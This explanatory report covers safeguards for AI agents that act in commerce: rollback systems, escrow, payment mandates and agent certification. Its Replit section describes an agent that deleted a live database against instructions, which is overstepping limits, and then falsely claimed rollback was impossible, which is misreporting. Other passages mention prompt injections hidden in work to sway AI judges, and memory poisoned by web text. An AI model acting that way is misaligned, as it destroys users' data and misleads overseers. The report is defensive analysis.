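*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to handle recovery, because an agent planning its own recovery may forget a step or invent one. The software sits between the agent and its tools and logs every call. If a call fails, the software retries it when the fault looks temporary, then queries a language model for an alternative. If neither works, the software goes backwards through the log, compensates for each completed action and reports what it has done to the agent.

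To undo a flight booking, the software needs the action that compensates for "book flight", which is "cancel flight", and the right booking number. A developer can supply these pairs of actions, or the tool's maker can include them in the tool's description. Otherwise the software uses a language model to work them out.

The researchers compared RAC with an ordinary agent, the same agent with written recovery instructions, and SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task and its compensations in advance. They wrote three tasks whose instructions did not mention the failures that would occur, and ran each three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

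| Task | Ordinary agent | With recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule jobs on machines that fail temporarily | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| The same, with machines that fail permanently | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The flight task most resembles the monitor order, because the software has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC failed it once with Gemini, and all four systems failed all three attempts with GPT-5.4. The comparison with SagaLLM is also imperfect, because its published code did not run and Perera's team had to modify it.

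On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, RAC succeeded in 97% of airline cases, 100% of retail cases and 99% of telecom cases. SagaLLM's results were within two percentage points in each category. The ordinary agent succeeded in 82%, 90% and 45%. "Success" includes declining a task without leaving side effects, so it doesn't always mean the customer got what they wanted.

If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is a potentially serious weakness, because an email tool with no matching compensation would count as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi instead treat an unknown tool as irreversible. This default causes more interruptions but seems much safer for tools that send messages or money.

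STRATUS applies a similar idea to cloud computing, where agents diagnose and repair faults in online services. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes STRATUS as dividing a repair into limited transactions and saving a checkpoint for each. A separate undo agent keeps a stack of the executed actions. The system keeps or reverses a repair based on a numerical measure of the fault's severity, so a failed repair should not leave the service worse off.

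*Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review, reports that STRATUS repaired faults at least 1.5 times as often as earlier agents on two benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Cloud services are well suited to rollback because the operator controls most of what the agent changes and can measure whether the service has improved. A purchasing agent, by contrast, has no comparable way to measure whether a supplier is satisfied.

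Broader tests of recovery are starting to appear. *UndoBench* (2026) has 36 workflows and 36 faults in eight areas of business. It is meant to separate an agent's ability to do a task from its ability to recover when an outside system fails partway through.

### When a restored agent repeats an action

Restoring an agent can cause a new mistake. Suppose the purchasing agent correctly orders 40 monitors at 10:00, runs into a software fault at 10:05, and restarts from a 9:55 checkpoint. Its restored context has no record of the order, so it orders another 40, and the supplier now expects to deliver 80.

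Waghmare and Sufi cite ACRFence, a 2026 system by Zheng, Yang and colleagues that addresses this hazard. It records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what the agent can retry after a restoration. Such a record must be stored outside the memory that the restoration resets, or it will be erased along with the agent's knowledge of the order.

Payment systems use unique request numbers to catch duplicates, but these help only if the restored agent sends the same number again. If its software generates a new one, the supplier can't easily tell an accidental repeat from a new order. The operator's software could prevent this by deriving the number from the task and the step, so that every attempt at "order monitors for request 118" carries the same number.

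AgentRewind avoids part of the problem by taking the steps before the checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. But the agent may repeat an outside action it took after the checkpoint, and its own note may be the only warning.

A rollback can make used approvals usable again in the same way. If a manager approved one $8,000 payment and the agent used that approval at 10:01, restoring the 9:58 state could make the approval look unused. The service that accepts approvals should therefore keep its own list of used approvals.

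### The Replit deletion and where to keep backups

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent not to make changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

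Lemkin wrote on X that the agent told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed all versions of the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

An agent's account of what it can recover is generated text and can be wrong, just like its account of what it has done. Someone who believed this agent might have spent days rebuilding records that were still in a working backup. After a deletion, the person in charge should stop the agent and check the backup system directly.

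The data survived because the agent had not in fact destroyed the saved versions. If an agent's credentials allow it to delete backups, one bad command or one attacker can remove both the live data and the copy. A separate account should therefore write the backups, and no credential the agent can reach should allow anyone to delete them, overwrite them or shorten how long they are kept. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) applies this principle by saving earlier states in a process that the agent can't modify.

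The firm also has to keep backups for longer than it might take to notice a problem. If an agent corrupted the stock database and the firm took 54 days to notice, as OpenAI did with the health portal, daily backups going back 30 days would contain no clean copy.

### Delaying actions that can't be undone

*Staging* gives people time to stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. The agent prepares the action, and separate software carries it out later. For example, the purchasing agent could put its email in an outbox that holds messages for an hour. An employee who noticed the wrong quantity in that time could delete the email before it reached the warehouse. Gmail's "undo send" feature works the same way, holding each message for a few seconds before sending it.

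The delay has to be longer than detection, decision and enforcement take together, so a one-hour hold would have been too short for a response as slow as the one in September. A hold can also do harm, since an hour's delay could make a warning about a dangerous delivery useless.

Operators can often get some of the same benefit by reordering steps. Zhai and colleagues recommend moving irreversible steps later and asking toolmakers to add ways to cancel. The purchasing agent could place a provisional order that the supplier confirms the next morning, and email the warehouse only after the confirmation. By then, an employee or a simple quantity check may have caught the extra zero.

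Waghmare and Sufi suggest basing an agent's freedom to act on the action's reversibility class. Under their policy, an agent may take R0 actions freely and R1 actions if it notifies someone afterwards. It needs approval or a budget for R2 actions and approval for each R3 action, and it may never take an R4 action on its own. Applied strictly, the policy would require a person to approve every email to an outsider. A firm that sends hundreds of routine messages a day would probably have to relax it.

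POLAR automates the decision. For each tool, an expert writes down which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and with what loss. Before the agent changes anything, the software looks for a sequence of actions *π* that would undo the proposed calls. It scores each step *u* from 0 to 1 and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

*φ*(*π*) = min *φ*(*u*)

The software blocks the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence. If the expert is fully confident that cancelling an order works and assigns the supplier's fee a loss of 0.05, the order scores 0.95 and goes ahead. A call that also emailed an outsider would score 0, even if the order were easy to cancel.

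Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of τ²-bench. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The other two, which had scored highest on those tasks without POLAR, scored lower with it. Five of the six models did worse on the retail tasks. POLAR probably blocked some actions that customers had wanted. The score measures whether the agent completed the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

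Where neither a delay nor a check is practical, the operator can use damage confinement instead. Patil and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may read email but not send it. They also point out that people accept different risks from different tools. Someone might tolerate an agent sending a pizza to the wrong address but refuse to let it use their bank account.

### Who may void a completed transaction?

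A bank may be technically able to reverse the $8,000 payment, but this doesn't give the firm a right to demand it. The supplier has accepted the order and may have bought 400 monitors from a manufacturer to fill it. If it has, a rollback determines who bears that cost but doesn't remove it.

The contract is the first place to look. In the example, the supplier's terms allow cancellation for $400, so the firm cancels and pays the fee. It might then try to recover the $400 from the vendor that runs the agent, but the vendor's terms may exclude or limit its liability.

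Without a cancellation clause, the firm would have to argue that the order was a mistake. Courts are often reluctant to undo a deal for this reason if the other side neither knew nor should have known about the error. Singapore's Court of Appeal applied this reasoning to automated trading in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). A fault on Quoine's currency exchange had led to trades at about 250 times the market price, in favour of the trading firm B2C2, and Quoine reversed them the next day. The court held by a majority that the reversal breached the contract, whose terms described completed orders as irreversible. To decide whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, the court looked at what the programmer who wrote B2C2's trading software had known.

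By that reasoning, the firm would have a weak case if the supplier's software accepted the order for 400 monitors automatically and nobody there suspected an error. Its case would be stronger if a salesperson had noticed that the order was ten times the usual size and kept quiet. Other countries' courts may decide differently.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, lets an individual avoid the effects of certain errors they make while dealing with another party's automated system, if the system gave them no chance to correct the error. The Act would not help the firm, because the firm isn't an individual and its own agent made the mistake.

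Participants can also agree in advance on who may void a transaction. US stock exchanges have rules for cancelling trades made at clearly erroneous prices, and used them to cancel more than 20,000 trades after the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. A marketplace for AI agents could, for example, let either side cancel a purchase within two hours if the quantity was more than five times the buyer's usual order.

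Such rules need limits. If buyers could void any order by blaming their agents, they could falsely claim a mistake whenever they found a cheaper supplier, and suppliers would have to raise their prices or refuse orders from agents. A short deadline, a fixed fee and a requirement to produce the agent's original instructions would discourage false claims. The firm would also be in a better position if a third party still held the $8,000 when the dispute began.

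## How can payment be held until the work is checked?

In *escrow*, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it only when the seller meets a stated condition. If the purchasing agent had paid its $8,000 deposit into escrow, the firm could have disputed the order for 400 monitors without first having to get the money back from the supplier.

A basic escrow has four steps:

1. The firm and the supplier agree on a price, a condition for release and a deadline. The firm pays the $8,000 to an escrow provider, which confirms to the supplier that it has the money.
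2. The supplier delivers the monitors.
3. Someone both sides accepted beforehand inspects the delivery.
4. The escrow provider pays the supplier if the delivery passes. It refunds the firm if the delivery fails or the deadline passes.

The agreement also needs a rule for disputes. For example, either side might have five days to appeal to an arbitrator, with the money staying in escrow until the arbitrator decides.

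### Escrow as a commitment device

Chan and colleagues treat escrow as one of several *commitment devices*, mechanisms that enforce commitments. Two parties who would both gain from a deal may still refuse it if neither can credibly promise to keep its side. A legal contract makes the promise credible because a party that breaks it can be sued. In an assurance contract, such as a Kickstarter campaign, people pledge money and are charged only if the total reaches a target.

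Agents could use such devices to fund shared projects, or to agree to avoid a risky activity as long as others do too. For example, Chan and colleagues imagine that agents running AI companies could commit not to build systems above some level of capability without adequate safeguards, provided their rivals do the same.

Many existing devices work through threats or social norms, and it is unclear how reliably a language model would respond to either. Escrow depends less on the agent's response because the money has already left the buyer's control. Chan and colleagues therefore expect software-based devices to be more useful in the short term. Their main example is the *smart contract*, a program that can hold digital money and pay it out according to its code. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A seller's agent can read the code and check that the money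 is there before starting work.

### Chargebacks and final payments

A supplier paid by card gets the money before any dispute. The cardholder can then ask the bank that issued the card to reverse the payment, which is called a *chargeback*, and the supplier can contest this with evidence such as a delivery record. US federal law lets consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges, but the firm, as a business, would probably depend more on the card network's rules. Chargebacks add little cost to the many purchases that nobody disputes, but a supplier can lose the money weeks after shipping the goods.

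Other payments are final at once. No bank can reverse most cryptocurrency transfers, for instance, so a buyer who wants the money back has to ask the seller for a refund or sue. x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services, has a basic payment method called "exact". *Scheme: authCapture*, the specification of a newer x402 method, describes "exact" as having no built-in way to return funds. That matters little when an agent pays a few cents for data that arrives immediately, but "exact" would be a poor way to pay a deposit on monitors that arrive next month.

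Escrow requires a check before payment, which adds effort and delay even to honest sales. It is most useful when the sum is large, the seller is unfamiliar and a later refund would be hard to get.

### What the user signs in a payment mandate

A dispute may depend on what the buyer authorised, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, provides signed evidence of this. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of *mandate*, or signed authorisation. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant. A payment mandate covers what it may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

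If the employee is present, the supplier first signs a checkout listing the items and price. The employee then reads it on a *trusted surface*, a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved, and signs both mandates.

If the employee will be absent, they sign *open* mandates in advance, which contain the agent's public key and limits on the purchase. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs *closed* mandates for that purchase with its own private key. The supplier's software checks the signatures and every limit that applies to the checkout, and it must treat a limit it doesn't recognise as a failure. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a supplier that is unsure it can meet the employee's needs can also require the employee to come back and confirm.

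Both closed mandates contain a hash of the supplier's signed checkout, so nobody can reuse them for a different order. UCP, the Universal Commerce Protocol that AP2 works alongside, requires the checkout mandate to include the supplier's full signed terms. The supplier can later use the mandates to prove which terms it offered and that the employee approved either those terms or limits that allowed them. The mandates don't prove that the monitors arrived or worked.

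AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines these limits, among others:

| Limit | What it could require of the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Amount range | Pay no more than $1,000 at a time |
| Budget | Spend no more than $5,000 in total |
| Recurrence | Pay once a month, at most 12 times |
| Allowed payees | Pay only this supplier |
| Execution date | Pay only during April |
| Expiry | Use the mandate within an hour |

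In one of AP2's examples, a user's mandate lets an agent spend up to $200 at one merchant and expires after an hour. The agent closes the mandate for $199 thirteen seconds after it was created. The file gives these amounts in cents, as 20000 and 19900, but another example gives a maximum of 100.50, although the definition requires a whole number of cents. If two companies' software interpreted the unit differently, the cap could be wrong by a factor of 100.

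A budget limits an agent's spending only if someone adds up the earlier payments. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting a mandate again unless the earlier attempt was rejected, because the agent could otherwise approve several purchases under one authorisation. AP2's documentation suggests having ordinary code check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it.

The supplier's deposit is $20 per monitor, or $800 for 40, so a $1,000 cap would have blocked the $8,000 payment. But the agent drafts the mandate. If it had written 400 monitors and $8,000, and the employee had signed without noticing, the supplier would have strong evidence that the firm approved the order.

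### Escrow in current payment standards

AP2 has no step in which anyone holds the money, and it leaves disputes to others. Its first version focuses mainly on cards, with bank transfers and digital currencies planned. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, has taken over standardising AP2.

*Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed the newer x402 method, which the project accepted in May 2026. The method can hold the buyer's money in escrow, or send it straight to the seller and allow a later refund. When a reviewer asked how a refund would work once the seller had the money, A1igator replied that a marketplace could guarantee refunds for reputable sellers, or that sellers could pay from their own funds or from a bond. A1igator agreed that longer escrow is always better for the buyer, but pointed out that sellers then wait for their money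 even if they rarely have to give refunds.

They also disagreed about who should control the money. The reviewer wanted it to be the facilitator, the service that submits x402 payments. A1igator objected that this would require too much trust in the facilitator and exclude independent arbiters. The specification allows either the facilitator or a smart contract to control the money, so a buyer has to find out who decides on refunds.

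*VCAP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an independent verifier confirms delivery before a marketplace releases the money. It is an individual submission to the IETF, not an adopted standard. The September version uses AP2 only as a source of authorisation and leaves custody of the money to an outside provider.

### How ERC-8183 works

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrow between agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain. It is still a draft. Each job has a *client* who pays, a *provider* who does the work and an *evaluator* who decides whether the provider gets paid. The client names the evaluator and sets a deadline when creating the job, which then moves through these states:

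| State | What has happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client has created the job | The client or provider sets a price, and the client pays or cancels |
| Funded | The contract holds the money | The provider submits the work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | The provider has submitted a reference to the work, such as its hash | The evaluator approves or rejects it |
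| Completed | The contract has paid the provider, minus any fee | Nothing |
| Rejected | The client has cancelled, or the evaluator has rejected the job and the contract has returned the money | Nothing |
| Expired | Someone has claimed a refund for the client after the deadline | Nothing |

Once the client has funded a job, it can't withdraw the money, which protects a provider that has started work. After the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund if the job is still in the Funded or Submitted state. This protects the client if the evaluator disappears, but a provider that delivered on time can lose the payment because the evaluator was slow. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, handles deadlines differently in its payment service, where an expired deadline blocks further action but someone still has to cancel the payment.

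An optional program called a *hook* can run before and after most steps and block them. The firm could use one to refuse any payment above $1,000. A hook can't block a refund after the deadline, so a faulty one can't trap the client's money permanently. The client chooses the hook when it creates the job, so if the client is an agent, the firm's own software should make this choice instead of the agent.

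The specification requires the client to state the expected price when it pays, so that the payment fails if the price has changed. Its sample code omits this check and lets only the provider set the price. A provider could therefore raise the price just before the payment goes through, up to the amount the client has allowed the contract to collect.

ERC-8183 has no appeal process, and a rejection or expiry is final. A participant in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread asked why clients can't release the money themselves, which would be faster when nobody disputes the work. A client can do this by naming itself as evaluator, but then the provider has no protection if the client takes the work and rejects it.

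Adoption seems to be at an early stage. In another post in the *ERC-8183* thread, a commenter welcomed what they believed was the first deployment outside a test network. CryptoSlate noted that the design does not by itself resolve disputes or ensure that the evaluator can be trusted, and that no method of verifying outcomes had become standard.

### Who decides whether the seller has delivered?

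A smart contract can reliably carry out the evaluator's decision, but it can't check whether the decision was right. Chan and colleagues point out that many agreements depend on facts outside the blockchain, such as the appearance of a building, and that smart contracts need a reliable digital source for those facts. A courier's tracking record could show that the monitors' boxes reached the warehouse, but not whether the monitors were inside.

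Software tests are fast and cheap if the parties can state the condition exactly. If an agent pays for a program that converts files, the evaluator can run it on 1,000 files and check the results. A dishonest seller who knows which files will be used could write a program that works only on those. For some calculations, the seller can instead supply a cryptographic proof that it did the work correctly. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments* proposes an escrow that pays when it receives such a proof. The idea goes back to a 2016 scheme for selling the solution to a sudoku. This method suits puzzles and computations better than monitors or legal advice.

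A human inspector can open the boxes, switch on a few monitors and judge things the agreement doesn't cover. This takes time and might cost $100, which is reasonable for an $8,000 deposit but far too much for a two-cent request. Inspectors also make mistakes, and a seller may try to bribe them.

An AI judge can read a report or examine photographs in seconds. In the *ERC-8183* thread, the operator of one such service described a test in which three models, Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, reviewed a piece of work. Two approved it, and one rejected it for lack of evidence. The resulting score of 0.667 was below the operator's threshold, so the evaluator refused payment, although a majority vote would have approved the work. One test can't show which rule is better or how often such a judge is right.

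Requiring more AI judges to approve the work catches more fraud but also rejects more honest work. Suppose each of three models misses 20% of frauds and wrongly rejects 10% of honest work, and their errors are independent. If all three must approve, they miss 0.8% of frauds but reject about 27% of honest work. Models often share weaknesses, so the real reduction in missed frauds would probably be smaller. A seller could also hide a prompt injection in the work, instructing every model to approve it.

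In ERC-8183's sample code, the evaluator can earn a fee for approving a job but gets nothing for rejecting it, which gives it a reason to approve poor work. A flat fee for each decision would avoid this. Another proposal in the *ERC-8183* thread would assign evaluators partly at random, so that a client can't pick a friendly one. It would also make them post a deposit that they lose if they judge badly, though somebody would still have to decide which judgements were bad.

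### How large a stake deters cheating?

Escrow alone may not deter a dishonest seller. If the check sometimes misses fraud and cheating costs nothing, the seller can keep trying and will sometimes get paid. The escrow provider can discourage this by requiring a *stake*, which is money the seller loses if the check detects fraud.

Let *P* be the payment, *S* the stake and *q* the probability that the check misses the fraud. A cheating seller gains *P* with probability *q* and loses *S* with probability 1 − *q*. Cheating has a negative expected return when

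*qP* < (1 − *q*)*S*

or equivalently when *S* > *qP*/(1 − *q*). For a payment of $8,000:

| Chance that the check misses the fraud | The stake must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | $421 |
| 0.2 | $2,000 |
| 0.5 | $8,000 |
| 0.6 | $12,000 |
| 0.9 | $72,000 |

The required stake rises steeply as the check gets worse, so a better inspection may be cheaper than a larger stake.

This calculation assumes a single sale, a seller who cares only about the average return, and a known value of *q* that the seller can't raise, for example by bribing the evaluator. It leaves out the expense of cheating, lawsuits, damage to the seller's reputation, and the profit from an honest sale, all of which would reduce the stake needed. If the supplier could earn $1,000 by delivering the monitors, a stake above $750 would be enough at *q* = 0.2, because cheating would bring in less than $1,000 on average.

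The check may also reject good deliveries from honest sellers. If it rejects 2% of them, an honest seller who stakes $12,000 loses an average of $240 of it per sale, in addition to the lost payments. The agreement also has to specify who receives a forfeited stake. If the buyer receives it, the buyer has a reason to report fraud that didn't happen.

### Locked money, delays and mistaken commitments

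Escrow ties up money that both sides could use elsewhere. At 8% annual interest, holding an $8,000 payment and a $12,000 stake for two weeks costs about $61. That is modest for one order, but a supplier with 100 such orders open at once would need $1.2 million for stakes. The supplier also can't use the deposit to buy the monitors, though it may have asked for the deposit for that purpose.

Disputes are especially awkward when the contract can only pay everything or nothing. If 38 of the 40 monitors work, an ERC-8183 evaluator must choose between full payment and a full refund. Coinbase's service lets a seller collect part of the held amount and return the rest.

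Chan and colleagues also warn that an agent may misunderstand its user and commit money to something the user doesn't want. Escrow offers little protection against this mistake. If the supplier delivers 400 working monitors, it has met the condition, and an honest evaluator should release the money. Under ERC-8183 the firm couldn't cancel after paying, so it could be worse off than under the supplier's ordinary terms, which allowed cancellation for $400.

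The parties can write other conditions into the agreement. Chan and colleagues suggest reversing a transaction if an independent third party finds that one agent jailbroke the other, or tricked it into ignoring its own safeguards. For ordinary mistakes, the firm could negotiate a cancellation period, and an escrow that allows partial payment could deduct the supplier's fee from the refund.

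## What can a certificate say about an agent, and who checks it?

Escrow protects the parties if a deal goes wrong. A *certificate* can help them decide beforehand whether to deal with an agent. It is a signed statement about the agent that others can verify and its issuer can revoke. For example, the supplier can't inspect the purchasing vendor's servers, but it could refuse large orders from any agent without a certified spending limit.

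### From a claim to a revocation

Suppose the vendor wants a certificate for its purchasing agent. The steps would be:

1. The vendor makes a claim, such as "a person approves every payment above $1,000".
2. It gives a certifier evidence, such as the code that enforces the limit, records of past approvals and a copy of the agent to test.
3. The certifier signs a file that contains the claim, the version of the agent it tested, the test date and an expiry date.
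4. The agent presents the certificate to the supplier, perhaps as part of its agent ID.
5. The supplier's software checks the signature, the expiry date and whether the certifier has revoked the certificate. It also checks that the certificate belongs to this agent.
6. The certificate ends when it expires, or earlier if the certifier learns that the claim is false and revokes it.

Chan and colleagues include matching the certificate to the agent in verification, because a genuine certificate is useless if any agent can present it. The certifier can put the agent's public key in the certificate, and the agent can then prove that it holds the matching private key. But the vendor could still run different software with the same key.

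The vendor can also make the claim itself, without a certifier. Its signature would then show only that the vendor made the claim.

### Which claims can someone verify?

The table lists some possible claims, roughly from the easiest to verify to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent runs this version of the software | Hardware attestation | Whether the software works properly |
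| The agent has no bank-transfer tool | Its configuration and credentials | Whether it can reach the bank another way, such as through a browser |
| A person approves payments above $1,000 | Code and approval records | Whether that person reads what they approve |
| The agent deletes confidential prices after a negotiation | Code and an inspection of its memory | Whether copies survive in somebody's logs |
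| The agent withstood 5,000 simulated attacks | Test records | How it handles attacks nobody tried |
| The agent will never overpay | No sufficient evidence exists | Nearly everything |

Even a perfect test result supports only a limited claim. If an agent has probability *p* of failing each test, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/*n*. After 5,000 passes the limit is 0.06%, so the agent could still fail about six times in 10,000 similar attacks. Real attackers may also succeed more often than the test attacks, because they can study the agent and try new methods.

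Chan and colleagues also suggest certifying an agent's capabilities. A stronger agent may be better at tricking a weaker one with prompt injections, so a user might want their agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. But operators can make an agent stronger after its release, for instance by giving it better tools. To account for this, a certifier would probably have to analyse the agent's activity log, and it is an open problem how to do that without compromising users' privacy.

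Chan and colleagues advise certifiers to include in a certificate only what they can feasibly know. Nobody can yet give a useful upper estimate of the chance that an agent will ever break a safety rule, and a certificate that implied otherwise would create false confidence.

Sometimes the counterparty can check the agent's work instead, as an escrow evaluator does, without knowing how reliable the agent is in general.

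### Hardware attestation, step by step

*Hardware attestation* uses a chip to prove which software a machine has loaded. A typical version works as follows:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and signs the matching public key.
2. The machine loads the agent's software into a protected area of memory, and the chip calculates a hash of it.
3. The supplier sends the machine a random number.
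4. The chip signs a report containing the hash, the random number and a public key that the software has created for this connection.
5. The supplier checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the random number is the one it sent. An old report would contain a different number.
6. The supplier compares the hash with the one in the certificate. If they match, it uses the public key in the report to secure the connection, so the vendor can't switch to another machine.

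This check proves that the machine loaded the software the certifier tested, but not that the software behaves well. If the tested version turns an order for 40 monitors into an order for 400, its hash is still valid.

The hash normally covers only what the machine loaded at the start, not the web pages, instructions and memories that the agent reads later. If the vendor rents its model from another company, attestation from the vendor's machine can cover only the software around the model, and the other company would have to provide attestation for its own servers.

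The vendor may also have physical access to the chip that is supposed to verify its claims. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can sign false reports.

### How a certificate goes out of date

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that certifies agents. In July 2026 it sent comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an AI system, including changes to its model, prompts, tools, permissions and memory.

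An update can make old test results irrelevant. If a vendor updates its agent every week and a certifier tests it every three months, the vendor releases about 13 versions between tests. The vendor may not know about an update if another company supplies the model and replaces it without notice.

A new tool can let an agent bypass a certified limit, even if the limit still works as certified. Suppose the $1,000 limit is part of the purchasing agent's card-payment tool. If the vendor adds a bank-transfer tool with no limit, the agent can pay $8,000 without approval, although the certified code is unchanged.

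Memory can change an agent's behaviour even if its software stays the same. The agent might read on a web page that a supplier's orders are "pre-approved", save this as a note and rely on it months later. The software's hash would not change. Chan and colleagues point out that claims about future behaviour can become outdated as an agent continues to operate.

If a certificate listed the software's hash and the permitted tools, and the supplier could verify both, it would fail the supplier's check as soon as either changed. Memory is harder to certify this way because it changes constantly. The certifier could set a short validity period, or require the vendor to clear the agent's memory regularly as a condition of certification.

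AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts if the operator can show that the rest is unchanged. This seems reasonable when an agent gets a new tool, but a new model could affect almost everything the agent does.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC launched a certification scheme, AIUC-1, in 2025. The July 2026 version has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some concern documents, such as a plan for responding to a security breach, while others require tests of the agent itself. For example, at least every three months, outside experts must test whether the agent makes unauthorised tool calls or gets access to restricted information. A tester might try to redirect the purchasing agent's deposit with a prompt injection.

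*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, which in February 2026 became the first firm authorised to audit against the standard. After the parties agree which agent to assess, AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, helps the vendor fix them and runs simulated attacks. An outside auditor then examines the evidence. Sensiba (2026), another accredited auditor, says the evidence includes production code, configuration and logs. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate.

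*AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide by Fin, which sells customer-service agents, states that the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided the technical tests continue at least every three months. A buyer should also ask whether the changes on AIUC's list would suspend the certificate before it expires.

The buyer also needs to know which controls the vendor chose. In AIUC-1, human approval of sensitive tool calls is a supplemental control, and a mechanism for intervening in real time is optional. A certified purchasing agent might therefore still be able to pay an $8,000 deposit without human approval.

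Someone choosing a vendor can look for an AIUC-1 trustmark in the public registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The registry is less useful to a supplier that has just received an order from an agent, because the supplier's software has to connect the certificate to that particular agent.

### Who checks the certifier?

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser sees several conflicts of interest in the certification. He notes that AIUC wrote the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The vendor decides which agent to submit and chooses its auditor, so auditors who want repeat business have a reason to be lenient. He compares this to companies paying the agencies that rate their credit, which contributed to inflated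 ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that careless certification would cost them money, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it insures. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk AIUC carries. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) says other insurers offer the coverage, so those insurers may bear at least some of the losses.

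The roles also overlap outside AIUC, because a certified company supplies tools for certifying others. Fieldguide (2026), which makes software for auditors, announced that its agents had earned the certificate. In the same announcement, an AIUC founder said that Fieldguide's platform supports AIUC-1 audits.

AIUC discloses its commercial interest and doesn't claim that certification guarantees safety. It also warns that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could give many institutions the same false confidence. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AIUC partnered on an assurance certification with the AICPA, the US accountants' body that governs the widely used SOC 2 security reports. The partnership could add some of the outside oversight that Zeltser found missing, depending on how much control the AICPA has over the tests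 and auditors.

### Auditing the developer instead

Some schemes assess a company rather than its agents. ISO 42001, for instance, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet it by having suitable policies, responsible staff and review procedures, but a supplier learns little from this about what one of the company's agents can buy.

State legislation has also addressed audits. Illinois SB 315 concerns outside audits of companies that develop advanced AI models. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report misconduct by auditors.

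An audit of a developer can cover things that a test of one agent would miss, such as whether staff follow the company's safety plan when a product is late. But Chan and colleagues warn that company audits could be ineffective if many users modify and run their own agents. For example, an audit of the company that trained the purchasing agent's model wouldn't reveal that the vendor had removed the spending limit.

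### The TRUSTe privacy seal

TRUSTe, now called TrustArc, sold a seal that websites displayed as evidence of good privacy practices. Chan and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Connolly and colleagues, which found that the company often did not make the checks it claimed to. The same year, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that TRUSTe had skipped annual reviews of certified companies more than 1,000 times.

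In a 2009 paper, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified and uncertified websites. Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a stricter competitor, seemed somewhat more likely to be trustworthy.

Edelman attributed the TRUSTe result to *adverse selection*, here meaning that the worst companies had the most reason to seek a seal. A careless company with no reputation can gain a lot from a seal that a well-known, careful company may not need. If the certifier checks very little, the seal attracts the companies it should exclude.

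Suppose 800 of 1,000 agent vendors are careful and 200 are careless. A tenth of the careful vendors apply for a certificate, and all of them pass. Half of the careless ones apply. The value of the certificate then depends on how many careless applicants the certifier rejects:

| Careless applicants rejected | Careless vendors among the certified | Careless vendors among the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 12% |
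| 80% | 20% | 20% |
| 95% | 6% | 21% |

In this example, the certifier has to reject 80% of the careless applicants before its certificate stops being a bad sign. The numbers are invented, but they show why a buyer judging a certificate needs to know who applies for it as well as how accurate the certifier is.

Chan and colleagues propose oversight of certifiers and transparency about their methods. An overseer could retest a random sample of certified agents and withdraw the accreditation of a certifier that had approved too many bad ones. A certifier could publish its testing procedures and failure rates but keep the exact test cases secret, so that vendors can't prepare for them.

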